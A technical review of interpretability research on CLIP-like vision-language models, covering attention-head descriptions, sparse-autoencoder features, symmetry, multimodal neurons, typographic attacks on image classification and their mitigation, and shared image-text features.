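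### Describing attention heads with text

An earlier method looked for properties such as number and place in parts of CLIP itself, without training an SAE. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the fact that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. CLIP's final image vector is therefore a sum of contributions, including one from every attention head. Leaving aside a technical correction for normalisation,

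$$M(I) = \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h}(I) + \text{contributions of the MLPs and the initial class token}$$

where $c_{l,h}(I)$ is what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds for image $I$. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a ViT-L model only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total.

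Since each contribution lies in the space that images and captions share, one can compare it with text. The algorithm, TextSpan, does this for one head at a time:

1. It collects the head's contributions for many images.
2. For each of 3,498 candidate descriptions, it measures how much the contributions vary along the description's direction.
3. It keeps the description with the greatest variance.
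4. It removes that direction from the contributions and from the other descriptions, then repeats the search.

With 60 descriptions per head, and everything else replaced by averages, the model still reached 72.77% on ImageNet. The descriptions therefore preserve most of what CLIP needs for that task. For some heads, the first five have an obvious theme:

| Theme | First five descriptions, shortened |
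|---|---|
| number | six subjects; four people; the number 3; the number 10; the number fifteen |
| place | the Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro; Cyprus; Seoul |
| season | winter; spring blooms; autumn leaves; summer; a posed shot |
| old film, but mixed | grainy old film; a detailed illustration; a beach sunset; the number 10; the number 5 |

The number head responds to both amounts and written numerals. A picture of the numeral 3 contains one object, so the head doesn't only count objects. Captions could explain the link, because "three" may describe either kind of picture. In one example, Gandelsman and colleagues used a counting head to search for pictures similar to a given one, and the results all contained two objects. This is encouraging, but they didn't control for size or layout, as Fu and colleagues later did.

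A head can represent many features, because its contribution is a vector of 768 numbers that can vary in many directions. Rio de Janeiro and Seoul, for example, are different directions within the same head. The head corresponds roughly to a property, such as place, and a feature to a value of that property, such as Italy. Several heads can represent the same property. An SAE trained on the residual stream receives the sum of their contributions, so one Italy feature could draw on all of them.

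The descriptions also depend on the candidates, which Gandelsman and colleagues generated with ChatGPT. They then asked it for more examples of patterns they had already noticed, such as colours and letters, which made those patterns easier to find in other heads. They also report that many heads have no clear role, possibly because the right description was missing from the candidates or because several heads work together.

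Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, measured how often a head's descriptions fit a single label. They had ChatGPT label each head based on its descriptions, then checked by hand whether at least three descriptions matched the label. The share of heads that passed ranged from 14.5% to 56.2% across six CLIP models. The highest figure, equivalent to 36 of 64 late heads, was for a ViT-L model trained on LAION-2B, the same kind of model as in the table above.

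Gandelsman and colleagues found causal evidence for the place heads using the Waterbirds dataset, where misleading backgrounds tend to make CLIP misclassify water birds photographed on land and land birds photographed on water. When they replaced the contributions of heads labelled as location heads with their averages, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave at most 57.7% in five attempts. The location heads thus supply much of the background information, although the experiment concerns land and water and doesn't show that any head represents a country. The gain was much smaller for the larger ViT-H model, from 37.2% to 43.3%.

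### The same concepts in CLIP and DINOv2

If a model learns from captions to connect Italian food with Italian ambulances, a model trained on images alone should be less likely to connect them. Stevens and colleagues tested this by comparing CLIP with DINOv2. Using ImageNet images, they trained SAEs with 24,576 features on patch activations from each model's next-to-last layer. When a concept had a CLIP feature, they looked for the closest DINOv2 feature.

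The closest DINOv2 match for Brazil fired on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps, so it wasn't a Brazil feature. For accidents, the closest match didn't reliably fire on all the examples, and other DINOv2 features responded only to particular visual aspects, such as crumpled metal. Stevens and colleagues conclude that training with language leads to cultural and semantic abstractions that purely visual training doesn't produce.

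The examples support a difference between these two dictionaries, but not the broader conclusion. The comparison favours CLIP because the researchers started with clear CLIP features and looked for counterparts in DINOv2. Starting from DINOv2's clearest features might have turned up concepts that CLIP's dictionary lacked. DINOv2 could also represent Brazil through several features together, which a search for a single match would miss. The researchers changed the features for feathers and sand and observed the effects, but they did not do this for the country or accident features.

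Cornet and colleagues made a more systematic comparison, using COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions. For each of 8,192 features from CLIP's last layer, they found its highest correlation, $\rho$, with any feature of another model. They then ranked the CLIP features by

$$\Delta = S \left[\left(\min_{G} \rho\right)^2 - \left(\max_{H} \rho\right)^2\right]$$

where $S$ is the feature's total activation. Group $G$ contains two other image encoders trained with captions, SigLIP2 and DFN, and a second SAE trained on the same CLIP model. Group $H$ contains DINOv2 and two models trained on ImageNet categories. If a feature's best correlations are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in the first group and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in the second, the bracket is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20.

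The top 1%, or 81 features, included the "to ride" and "old photo" features, one for several kinds of train, and others for African animals and Italian food. Features for zebras alone or pizzas alone did not score high. So the models trained without captions seem to have features for many of the same objects, but not for groups such as "elephants, zebras and giraffes". Because the ranking multiplies by total activation, it probably leaves out features for countries that rarely appear in COCO.

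### Whether captions explain the difference

CLIP and DINOv2 also had different training images. A model trained on more photographs of Rio de Janeiro might have a better Brazil feature for that reason alone.

Cornet and colleagues looked for the influence of language by repeating their ranking with BERT and DeBERTa, two language models given only the COCO captions. CLIP's image features for old photos, rooms of a house, types of vehicle, children in particular situations and pets behaving oddly again ranked near the top. Sixteen features were in the top 81 of both rankings, whereas two random selections would share about one. Some of that overlap comes from the method, because both rankings use the same total activations and the same comparison with group $H$. The list for the language models also omits geography and "to ride", two of the clearest candidates for an effect of language. Geography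 may be missing because COCO captions don't name countries often enough.

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, on the same 10 million images with the same architecture, and gave only CLIP the captions. Linear probes on ImageNet scored about the same for both, with 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. In classifying cars by model, however, CLIP scored 74.7% and DINO 54.1%. When the two differed on whether a pair of images was similar, CLIP tended to group images by type of object or written text, and DINO by colour and style.

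This is the best evidence that captions themselves change what a model represents. The evidence concerns whole image vectors, so it doesn't show that captions produce single features for Brazil or accidents. SAEs trained on these two encoders could test that, because different pictures couldn't explain a country feature found only in CLIP.

Captions probably matter much less for style and image quality. Liu and colleagues measured the average similarity between pictures of different letters and numerals, where a lower score means better separation. CLIP scored 0.713 and DINO scored 0.877. For simple patterns such as grids, dots and checks, DINO did slightly better, with 0.478 against CLIP's 0.497. Pixelation looks much more like a grid of squares than a word, so a model could plausibly learn a feature for it from pictures alone.

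## Symmetry as a test of abstract features

A picture has mirror symmetry if flipping it about some line leaves it unchanged. If $I(x, y)$ is the brightness at height $y$ and distance $x$ to the right of a vertical line, the picture is symmetric about that line when

$$I(x, y) = I(-x, y)$$

for every $x$ and $y$. Photographs only come close to this, so their symmetry is a matter of degree.

Symmetry is a good test of whether a dictionary has abstract features because it depends on how the parts of a picture relate, not on what they show. It also has an exact definition, unlike concepts such as Italy or the 1950s, and a researcher can break a picture's symmetry while changing little else.

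### Repetition, pairs and symmetrical things

Symmetry and repetition are different properties. A row of pixels with the values 1 2 3 3 2 1 is symmetric because it reads the same backwards, while 1 2 3 1 2 3 repeats but is not symmetric, because reversing it gives 3 2 1 3 2 1. Many real patterns, such as a row of identical arches, have both properties.

Symmetry is also different from being a pair. Two corgis facing the same way are a pair but lack mirror symmetry, while a single face seen from the front has it.

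A feature for symmetry is hardest to distinguish from one for things that usually look symmetric, such as butterflies, faces and cathedrals. A feature that fires on all of these might track symmetry, or it might track large, centered subjects photographed from the front. A face in profile can help separate symmetry from subject matter, because it shows a face that isn't symmetric.

### How a network responds to flipped pictures

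Researchers also use "symmetry" to describe how a network's activations change when its input is rotated or flipped. A feature $f$ is invariant to reflection if $f(MI) = f(I)$ for every picture $I$, where $MI$ is the mirror image. A good corgi feature has this property, since a mirrored corgi is still a corgi. A symmetry feature would have to be active only when $MI$ is close to $I$, which is a much stronger requirement.

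*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) studied how the network responds to rotated and flipped pictures. A group crosscoder is a variant of an SAE that takes the activation for one picture and reconstructs the activations for many transformed versions of it. Gorton used 32 versions, consisting of 16 rotations with and without a flip. Each feature's direction therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version, and comparing them shows how a rotation or flip changes the feature. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature matched itself after half a turn, because a line looks the same when rotated by 180 degrees.

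Neither feature detects symmetric pictures, and the network was InceptionV1, an image classifier, not a vision-language model. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concerns how a network responds to its input. It separates activations into invariant features and a learned transformation that describes how activations change with the input. Its features were more useful for linear probes than those of ordinary SAEs, but its reconstructions were worse.

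### The nearest reported features

No dictionary for a vision-language model seems to contain a well-documented feature for mirror symmetry. The closest case in CLIP is Fry's feature for repeated identical animals or people, but it concerns repetition rather than symmetry, and the evidence for it is a grid of the images that activate it most strongly.

*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports other features related to symmetry, from an SAE trained on ImageNet activations in the middle of Gemma 3's image encoder, a version of SigLIP. One group of features is described as representing repeating patterns and textures. The paper says two more features "seemingly" represent depth and perspective, which earlier work had reported as unique to DINOv2. These descriptions come from a language model's explanations.

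Depth and perspective depend on the layout of a whole picture, as symmetry does, so these features make a symmetry feature somewhat more plausible. They could also be mistaken for a symmetry feature, because some pictures, such as a photograph taken straight down a corridor, have strong perspective and are nearly symmetric.

The lack of a reported symmetry feature is weak evidence that none exists. Such a feature would probably have a low MonoSemanticity score because symmetric things don't have to look alike, so anyone who browses a dictionary from the highest scores down would miss it.

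A better reason for doubt is that an SAE can't compute symmetry by itself. Its encoder takes a weighted sum of activations and applies a threshold. If two mirrored pixels, $a$ and $b$, are each either 0 or 1, they match when both are 0 or both are 1. For any weights, the two values of $w_1 a + w_2 b$ in the matching cases add up to $w_1 + w_2$, and so do the two values in the mismatched cases. The sum therefore can't be above a threshold for both matches and below it for both mismatches. CLIP's own layers have to compare the two sides before an SAE could find a feature for the result. Self-attention makes this comparison possible, but training on captions rarely rewards it.

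### Probes on symmetric columns

The best evidence on whether these models represent symmetry comes from linear probes. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 image encoders, including two sizes of CLIP. Each probe labeled image patches as figure (the foreground object) or ground (its surroundings). The researchers trained the probes on ordinary photographs, then applied them unchanged to synthetic pictures that each isolate one visual cue.

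Each symmetry picture has four vertical columns separated by wavy edges. Columns with mirror-symmetric outlines count as figure, and the others as ground. Random textures or colours fill the columns, so only the outlines show which columns are figure. The design comes from 1920s experiments on human vision that tested whether people tend to see symmetric regions as objects.

The researchers also trained a second set of probes directly on each kind of synthetic picture. These are the accuracies for the larger CLIP and DINOv2 models:

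| Cue that marks the figure | CLIP, trained on photographs | CLIP, trained on the cue | DINOv2, trained on photographs | DINOv2, trained on the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surrounded by background | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| convex outline | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| parallel outlines | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| symmetric outlines | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

On the symmetry pictures, the probes trained on photographs scored between 0.50 and 0.57 across all 25 encoders. Simple rules based on a region's area or position scored 0.50 to 0.52. Both CLIP models scored 0.53, so their probes were hardly better than guessing. With direct training, the smaller CLIP model reached 0.67 and the larger one 0.73.

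The gap means that CLIP's activations contain some information about symmetric outlines, but the direction separating objects from backgrounds in photographs captures almost none of it. This doesn't show that CLIP ignores symmetry, because the probes trained on photographs never had to recognise it, and a model could represent symmetry without treating symmetric regions as objects. The paper notes that researchers still debate how much people rely on symmetry as a cue.

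An accuracy of 0.73 is also far from reliable. A probe can combine hundreds of directions, so this result could come from a single symmetry feature, from symmetry spread over many features, or from features for something related, such as the width of a column at different heights.

DINOv2's lead over CLIP fits the idea that training on captions does little to make a model represent symmetry. But the two models were also trained on different pictures, and the pattern isn't consistent. The original DINO, which also learned without captions, scored 0.65 with direct training, slightly below the CLIP model of the same size.

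### Scoring symmetry and finding its axis

Some methods measure symmetry without needing a feature for it. Woehrer (2026), in *Classical Versus Deep Mirror-Symmetry Scoring*, compared 13 of them. Every method describes a picture in some way, describes its mirror image in the same way, and measures how well the two descriptions agree. The test was whether a method gives a higher score to the axis that people had marked than to copies of that axis shifted or rotated slightly. If $\mathrm{AUC}$ is the share of wrong axes that the true axis beats, averaged over pictures, then

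$$\text{skill} = 2 \cdot \mathrm{AUC} - 1$$

A method that ranks the true axis above 9 of 12 wrong axes on a picture has a skill of 0.5 on that picture, compared with 0 for guessing.

The best method used activations from an early stage of a frozen image classifier and had a skill of 0.83. A classical method that counts the orientations of edges scored 0.80 and ran more than 300 times faster. A method can therefore score well without a neural network or a symmetry feature. Even the method that uses the frozen classifier compares the two sides outside the network.

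The benchmark included no CLIP model, but one of its results may apply to CLIP. On 40 artworks, two vision transformers with 16-pixel patches scored 0.39 and 0.61, while one with 8-pixel patches scored 0.67, about the same as most other networks. The samples are too small to distinguish 0.61 from 0.67 with confidence. If the pattern is real, coarse patches lose some of the detail needed to compare the two sides of an image, and CLIP's patches are 14 to 32 pixels wide.

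*CLIPSym* (Yang, Rahman and Yeh, 2025) adds to CLIP a decoder that estimates how likely each pixel is to lie on a mirror axis or to be the centre of a rotational symmetry. The system beat earlier methods on three datasets, and starting from CLIP's trained weights improved its results.

Their motivation was that about 10% of captions in LAION-400M, a large collection of web pictures, contain words related to shape or symmetry. Their examples, "rectangle", "circle" and "oval", name shapes that happen to be symmetric. They also think the captions are unlikely to mention symmetry axes, so their prompts are lists of common objects, such as "apple cloud table".

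CLIPSym is weak evidence for a symmetry feature in CLIP, because Yang and colleagues fine-tuned both of CLIP's encoders on pictures with marked symmetry axes. CLIP's original training could also have helped without producing a symmetry feature, since a model that can already locate a face only has to learn that the axis runs down the nose.

Complete vision-language models can answer some questions about symmetry. On four types of symmetry and pattern puzzle in *SPHINX* (Alam, Chae and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 scored 50.0% and people scored 69.9%. Of the 25 tasks, identifying the type of mirror symmetry in a picture was among the five where GPT-5 came closest to people or beat them. Newer models have since replaced those in the study. A correct answer could also come from the language model comparing several parts of the picture, without any single feature for symmetry.

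### Whether one patch can carry symmetry

A single patch shows too little of a picture to reveal whether the whole is symmetric, but after several layers of self-attention, its token can contain information from other patches. The probes on symmetric columns show that this happens to some extent. They classified one patch at a time, and the researchers excluded patches on the border between figure and ground. The remaining patches contained only texture or colour, so any information about the outlines must have come from other patches.

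Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measured the information scope of CLIP's features, meaning how far they depend on the wider picture. They took two crops of the same picture, one shifted diagonally by a single patch. Most patches appear in both crops with the same pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ slightly. A feature with local scope should fire on the same patches in both crops.

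Their Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) measures how far a feature's activation moves between two crops. If a feature fires on a single patch in the first crop and on a patch three columns and four rows away in the second, its activation has moved a distance of 5. For a 16-by-16 grid, the crops share an area of 15 by 15 patches, and dividing the distance by that area's diagonal gives 5/21.2, or 0.24. The score is the average of this value over the five pictures that activate the feature most. For the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, Ro and colleagues classed features scoring above 0.20 as global, which covered 4,881 of the 32,768 features.

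The global features fire mainly on outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with unusually large activations. Outlier tokens often appear in plain areas such as the background. Earlier work found that they hold information about the whole picture and little about their own patch. In the ViT-B/16 version, the global features' activation averaged 83.5 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on other tokens.

The right way to read a map of where a symmetry feature fires depends on how CLIP represents symmetry. If CLIP compares the two sides locally, the feature should fire along the axis of symmetry and stay there when the crop shifts. If CLIP stores symmetry as a summary of the whole picture, the feature may fire on a patch of empty sky and move elsewhere after the shift. In that case, activation on the sky would not be evidence against labeling the feature "symmetry".

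A high CDS is not evidence of an abstract meaning either. In Ro and colleagues' examples, the top images of global features usually had less in common than those of local features. Removing the global features also slightly improved linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet in all three CLIP models tested. Some global features may represent abstract properties of the layout, but others may have no clear meaning.

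CLIP could also store symmetry in the class token. A feature found only there could affect how CLIP matches pictures with captions but not how LLaVA answers questions, since LLaVA receives only the patch tokens.

### A test for a symmetry feature

To test a candidate feature, one could start with half a picture and build three complete pictures from it:

- In the symmetric version, the other half is its mirror image.
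- In the broken version, the mirrored half sits slightly too low, by perhaps 5% of the picture's height.
- In the repeated version, the other half is an unflipped copy.

A plain strip down the middle of all three would hide the seam, which would otherwise be smooth in the symmetric version and abrupt in the others. The pictures should include faces, buildings and random patterns. The random patterns are essential because they belong to no familiar category. A true symmetry feature and its main rivals should respond differently:

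| Picture | Symmetry | Repetition | A pair | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| symmetric face | fires | stays off | stays off | fires |
| broken face | weaker | stays off | stays off | fires |
| symmetric building with rows of windows | fires | fires | stays off | stays off |
| broken building | weaker | fires | stays off | stays off |
| symmetric random pattern | fires | stays off | stays off | stays off |
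| broken random pattern | weaker | stays off | stays off | stays off |
| repeated random pattern | stays off | fires | stays off | stays off |
| two copies of a corgi, facing the same way | stays off | fires | fires | stays off |

A repetition feature might also respond to flipped copies, in which case it would fire on the symmetric random pattern. It should then fire just as strongly when one half is moved down to break the symmetry, because the move doesn't change how often anything repeats.

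The comparison should use symmetric and broken versions of the same picture, since a picture's content also affects activations. Suppose a feature is more active on the symmetric version for 95 of 100 faces, 90 of 100 buildings and 52 of 100 random patterns. On Woehrer's scale, its skill is 0.90, 0.80 and 0.04. It probably responds to normal-looking faces and buildings, and breaking the symmetry makes them look less normal. The size of the drop also matters. If activation always falls from 5.0 to 4.9, the skill is perfect, but the feature is mostly responding to something else.

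The position of the axis also needs to vary. If the axis runs exactly between two columns of patches, every patch on the left has a mirror image among the patches on the right. Moving the axis by four pixels destroys this match, though the picture is still symmetric about the new axis. A feature that fires only when the patches match depends on how the axis lines up with the patch grid, not just on symmetry. Rotating the finished pictures by 90 degrees would show whether the feature detects mirror symmetry in general or only about a vertical axis.

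To find a candidate symmetry feature, one could rank all the features in a dictionary by how well they separate symmetric random patterns from ones with broken symmetry, as Beattie and colleagues did with butterflies. With tens of thousands of features, some will separate a small set of patterns by chance, so the top-ranked feature has to be tested on new patterns, and then on faces and buildings. If no feature passed, a linear probe trained on the same patterns would help show whether the information was missing from CLIP itself or only from the dictionary.

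## One concept in pictures and in words

A feature for dogs might respond to a photograph of a dog, to the word "dog" printed on a sign, or to a sentence about dogs. Researchers call a feature multimodal if it responds to one concept in both images and language. In practice, they use the term for three different claims about a feature for X:

1. It fires on photographs and drawings of X.
2. It fires on pictures of the written word for X.
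3. It fires on text about X that the model receives as text.

A feature can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. The first doesn't involve language, so even a model trained without captions could have a feature that meets it. The second requires a model that can read. The third can hold only where pictures and text share activations, such as the final space in which CLIP compares them or the language model inside LLaVA. It can't hold inside CLIP's image encoder, which takes only images as input.

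### Neurons for Spider-Man, surprise and East Africa

The best-known evidence for the first two claims comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which examines single neurons in CLIP. It mostly studies a version whose image encoder is a convolutional network, an older design than the vision transformer. One neuron fired on photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and pictures of the word "spider". The paper compares this neuron to neurons that a 2005 study found in the human brain, which responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. In the paper, "text" means words that appear in an image, so the results don't bear on the third claim.

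Another neuron fired on surprised faces, even mostly hidden ones, and on the written slang "OMG!". Neurons for geographic regions responded to place names, architecture and clothing from their region, and to its location on an unlabelled world map. The general United States neuron usually did not fire for cities covered by a narrower neuron, such as one for the West Coast. This looks like absorption, but in the model's own neurons rather than in SAE features.

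In a sample of 50 neurons, the researchers in the 2021 study judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic. Pach and colleagues' results for raw neurons were far worse, partly because their score penalises dense activations. The neurons in the 2021 study are also more likely to match single features because each passes through a ReLU.

Reading also produces groupings that make little sense visually. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have little in common except their spelling. Another responds to angels, the words "Los Angeles" and California on a map.

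Goh and colleagues also labelled more than 400 images that activated an East Africa neuron to different degrees. Flags and country names activated it most strongly, but medium activations are much more common and seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people shown. The label "East Africa" therefore describes the top images better than it describes most of the images that activate the neuron.

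A model can also recognise something without having a neuron for it. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same work, notes that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron.

### Typographic attacks

If a neuron responds to both an object and a word, writing the word on a picture may make the model report the object. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack. They printed a short text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted how often a linear probe on CLIP's activations then chose the target category:

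| Text added | Target category | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

They found all of these except "shark" by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to text. The piggy bank neuron, for example, also responded to "price" and "cheap". So the neurons' responses predicted which words would change the output, which is better evidence than a grid of top images. "Meow" also worked, which shows that the word doesn't have to be the object's name.

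A picture of a Chihuahua covered in the word "pizza" contains both a dog and the word, but the classifier has to choose one label, so the attack doesn't show that CLIP can't tell a word from a thing. Captions on the internet often repeat text from the picture, so CLIP's training rewards attention to that text. But anyone who wants to know what object is in the picture still gets the wrong answer. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that such attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models tested on the SCAM benchmark.

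Later work traced this reading of text to particular attention heads in CLIP's vision transformers. *Dyslexify* (2025) varied how much certain heads attended to image patches when passing information to the class token. CLIP became more likely to predict the written label when these heads attended more to the patches, and the true object when they attended less.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained dictionaries with separate features for each head in the last fifth of the layers of five CLIP models. In some heads, most features fired on pictures that looked alike, such as Siamese cats, while in others most fired on pictures that shared little except similar printed words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". When the researchers stopped the second kind of head from passing patch information to the class token,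 average accuracy rose from 45.6% to 82.4% on one set of attacked pictures and by 15 to 18 points on three other sets. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 81.5% to 80.5%.

CLIP therefore seems to recognise objects and read words in partly separate heads. The researchers identified the reading heads by the low similarity of the images that activated their features, which is a weakness because a head for symmetry would have low similarity too. However, a second method, which chose heads by how much their features relied on patches with added text, also worked well, reaching 75.8% on the first set. An earlier paper by the same group, *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), reports that adjusting CLIP's heads also helps larger models answer questions about attacked pictures.

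### Separate features for pictures and captions

To test the third claim, researchers have to give the model both pictures and text. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on the final vectors of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each model they used 600,000 vectors from COCO's pictures and captions. They then gave each feature a modality score, the share of its average activation that comes from images:

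$$\text{modality}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

A feature with an average activation of 0.03 on images and 0.01 on captions scores 0.75. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, meaning they fired almost only on captions or almost only on images. The split was even sharper among features with the highest average activations.

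A score near 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the pictures and words share a meaning either. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a feature that fires on pictures of pugs and on the word "umpire", and such a feature could score exactly 0.5.

If the features are separate, something has to connect them, because CLIP does match pictures with captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for pairs of features that fire on matching inputs and point in similar directions. Their bridge score for image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ is

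$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right] \times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

where the average runs over matching pairs of pictures and captions, and $d_i \cdot d_j$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions. Suppose a surfboard feature has activations of 2, 2, 0 and 0 on four pictures, and a feature for text about surfing has activations of 1, 3, 0 and 0 on their captions. The average product is 2. If the directions have a similarity of 0.4, the bridge score is 0.8. In the real dictionaries, a picture feature for surfboards connects to a whole cluster of related caption features.

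The score is biased towards features that fire often. Two features that fire with strength 1 on the same 1% of pairs have an average product of 0.01, while two unrelated features that each fire with strength 1 on a random half of the pairs average 0.25. Two features can also score highly because they are associated, even if they don't have the same meaning. For example, a picture feature for koalas could have a strong bridge to a caption feature for eucalyptus.

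Many features fired only on pictures or only on captions, even though their directions were poor at telling image vectors from text vectors. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the way the SAE keeps only the strongest features. Suppose a feature has to exceed 0.50 to fire. If pictures of surfboards reach 0.55 and captions about surfboards reach 0.48, it fires only on the pictures, although both score almost the same along its direction.

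### The equal-energy assumption

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that shared features do carry the information that connects pictures and captions. They explicitly contrast this with the earlier paper, although Thomas Fel is an author of both. They start from the assumption that a truly shared concept has the same average energy, or squared activation, in images and in text:

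$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}\left[z_k^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\left[z_k^2\right]$$

To find such features, they use an MP-SAE, which picks its features one at a time, and add a small term to its loss that rewards activating the same features for a picture and its caption. The choice of SAE matters too. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) had found that an MP-SAE trained on COCO pictures and captions had many features with modality scores near 0.5. Perhaps once the first few features have accounted for the difference between pictures and text, what remains of a zebra photograph and a zebra caption is much more alike.

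The extra term could create the shared features it is supposed to find, so Dhimoïla and colleagues tested it on artificial data with known features. When each shared concept had the same direction in both modalities, the modified SAE matched the true activations with an accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary one. When the directions differed, both scored 0.82. The term therefore did not lower accuracy when the directions differed, though 0.52 is still far from full recovery when they matched.

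They then trained both versions on a million vectors from each of six CLIP and SigLIP models. The modified SAE reconstructed the vectors about as well as the ordinary one. One measure compares how much shared features and single-modality features contribute to the match between pictures and captions. It rose from 0.33 to 4.23 for the smaller CLIP model. The paper describes the increase as more than tenfold across models, but in the other five the measure rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.9.

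The most direct test was to delete every single-modality feature and see whether the vectors could still match pictures with captions. Recall, the rate at which a search finds the right match, fell by at most 0.021 in five models and by 0.125 in the smaller CLIP model. The deletion also nearly closed the modality gap, the tendency of image and text vectors to occupy separate regions of the space. An older method that only shifts the image and text averages together left the regions separate.

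However, equal energy is a questionable definition of a shared concept. Many photographs show grass that their captions don't mention, so a feature that detects grass perfectly might fire with strength 2 on 10% of pictures but only 2% of captions. Its energies would be 0.4 and 0.08, and it would fail the test.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

The two findings may describe the same vectors in different ways. Suppose CLIP represents a zebra photograph as a zebra direction plus a direction common to all pictures, and a zebra caption as the same zebra direction plus one common to all text. The three directions are at right angles and have strength 1. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both vectors perfectly:

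| Dictionary | Features | Active per input | L1 penalty per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared | zebra; picture; text | 2 | 2 |
| separate | zebra in a picture; zebra in text | 1 | 1.41 |

Sparsity favours the separate dictionary, just as it favours merging "dog" into a corgi feature. The separate dictionary's two features for a concept have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and fire on matching pairs, so they would have a high bridge score. But with 1,000 concepts, the separate dictionary needs 2,000 features and the shared one only 1,002. The separate dictionary's sparsity advantage also shrinks when a picture contains many concepts, because the shared dictionary uses the picture feature only once per picture.

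This can't explain every single-modality feature. A feature for "zebra in a picture" would be good at telling pictures from text, but many of the real directions were not. The explanation based on selecting the strongest features fits those better. Under either explanation, the SAE's rules could produce separate features from a direction that CLIP uses for both pictures and text.

The deletion experiment supports that reading, because if matching still works after the deletion, the shared features are sufficient for it. But this doesn't show that the shared dictionary is the only correct one. A BatchTopK dictionary describes the same model, yet deleting all its single-modality features would leave very little to match with.

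### Sparse CLIP

Qin and colleagues avoid the choice between dictionaries by building sparse features into CLIP itself. They widen the last layer of each encoder to 55,296 outputs, 72 times the usual number, and add a ReLU that sets negative outputs to zero. Their training uses no reconstruction loss and no penalty for active features. After training on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, the sparser of their two models had about 260 features (0.47%) active on an average input.

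The training loss explains why such features should be multimodal. If no activation is negative, a feature raises the similarity of a picture and a caption only when both activate it. Suppose a picture activates "dog" at 3 and "grass" at 4, while its caption activates "dog" at 3 and "cute" at 4. Their cosine similarity is 9/25, or 0.36. Without "grass" and "cute", it would be 1. Training on matching pairs therefore discourages features that only the picture or only the caption activates.

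Most features were multimodal by the modality score that Papadimitriou and colleagues used, and they already were after 1% of the training. The researchers could therefore name a feature by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and taking the words that activated it most. The top images for the "dog" feature included photographs, logos and pictures of text, so this feature illustrates all three claims.

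A feature's name can change during training. One feature was first named "goatee", then "Ryan Gosling", and finally "David Beckham". Another first responded to red fruits and assorted creatures, then narrowed to rose hips, and finally responded to both dog roses and their hips.

The sparser model matched an ordinary CLIP model's average accuracy on six standard classification tests (75.1%), but it was worse at retrieval. It ranked the right caption first for 57.0% of pictures, compared with 62.7% for ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues suspect that it concentrates on a picture's main subject, while captions often mention several things. They also caution that findings about a model trained this way don't directly transfer to ordinary CLIP. The results show that a model can work well with shared features, but not that existing models have them.

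### Pictures inside a language model

In LLaVA, image tokens and words pass through the same layers of the language model, so the same feature can respond to either. An early study, *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), found neurons that responded to the content of images in a transformer trained only on text. Changing these neurons could remove a concept from an image's caption. *Line of Sight* cites a similar result for Claude, Anthropic's language model, where an SAE trained only on text had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. This is good evidence that images and text share a direction in the model, because the link could not have come from training the SAE on images.

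Evidence from LLaVA itself is more tentative. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the top 1% of active features in LLaVA-1.5 for pictures of an ImageNet category with those for text about the same category. The two sets overlapped for most of the categories examined, but the paper calls these results preliminary and qualitative. Some overlap could come from features that are active on almost everything, and comparing the pictures with text about a different category would test for this.

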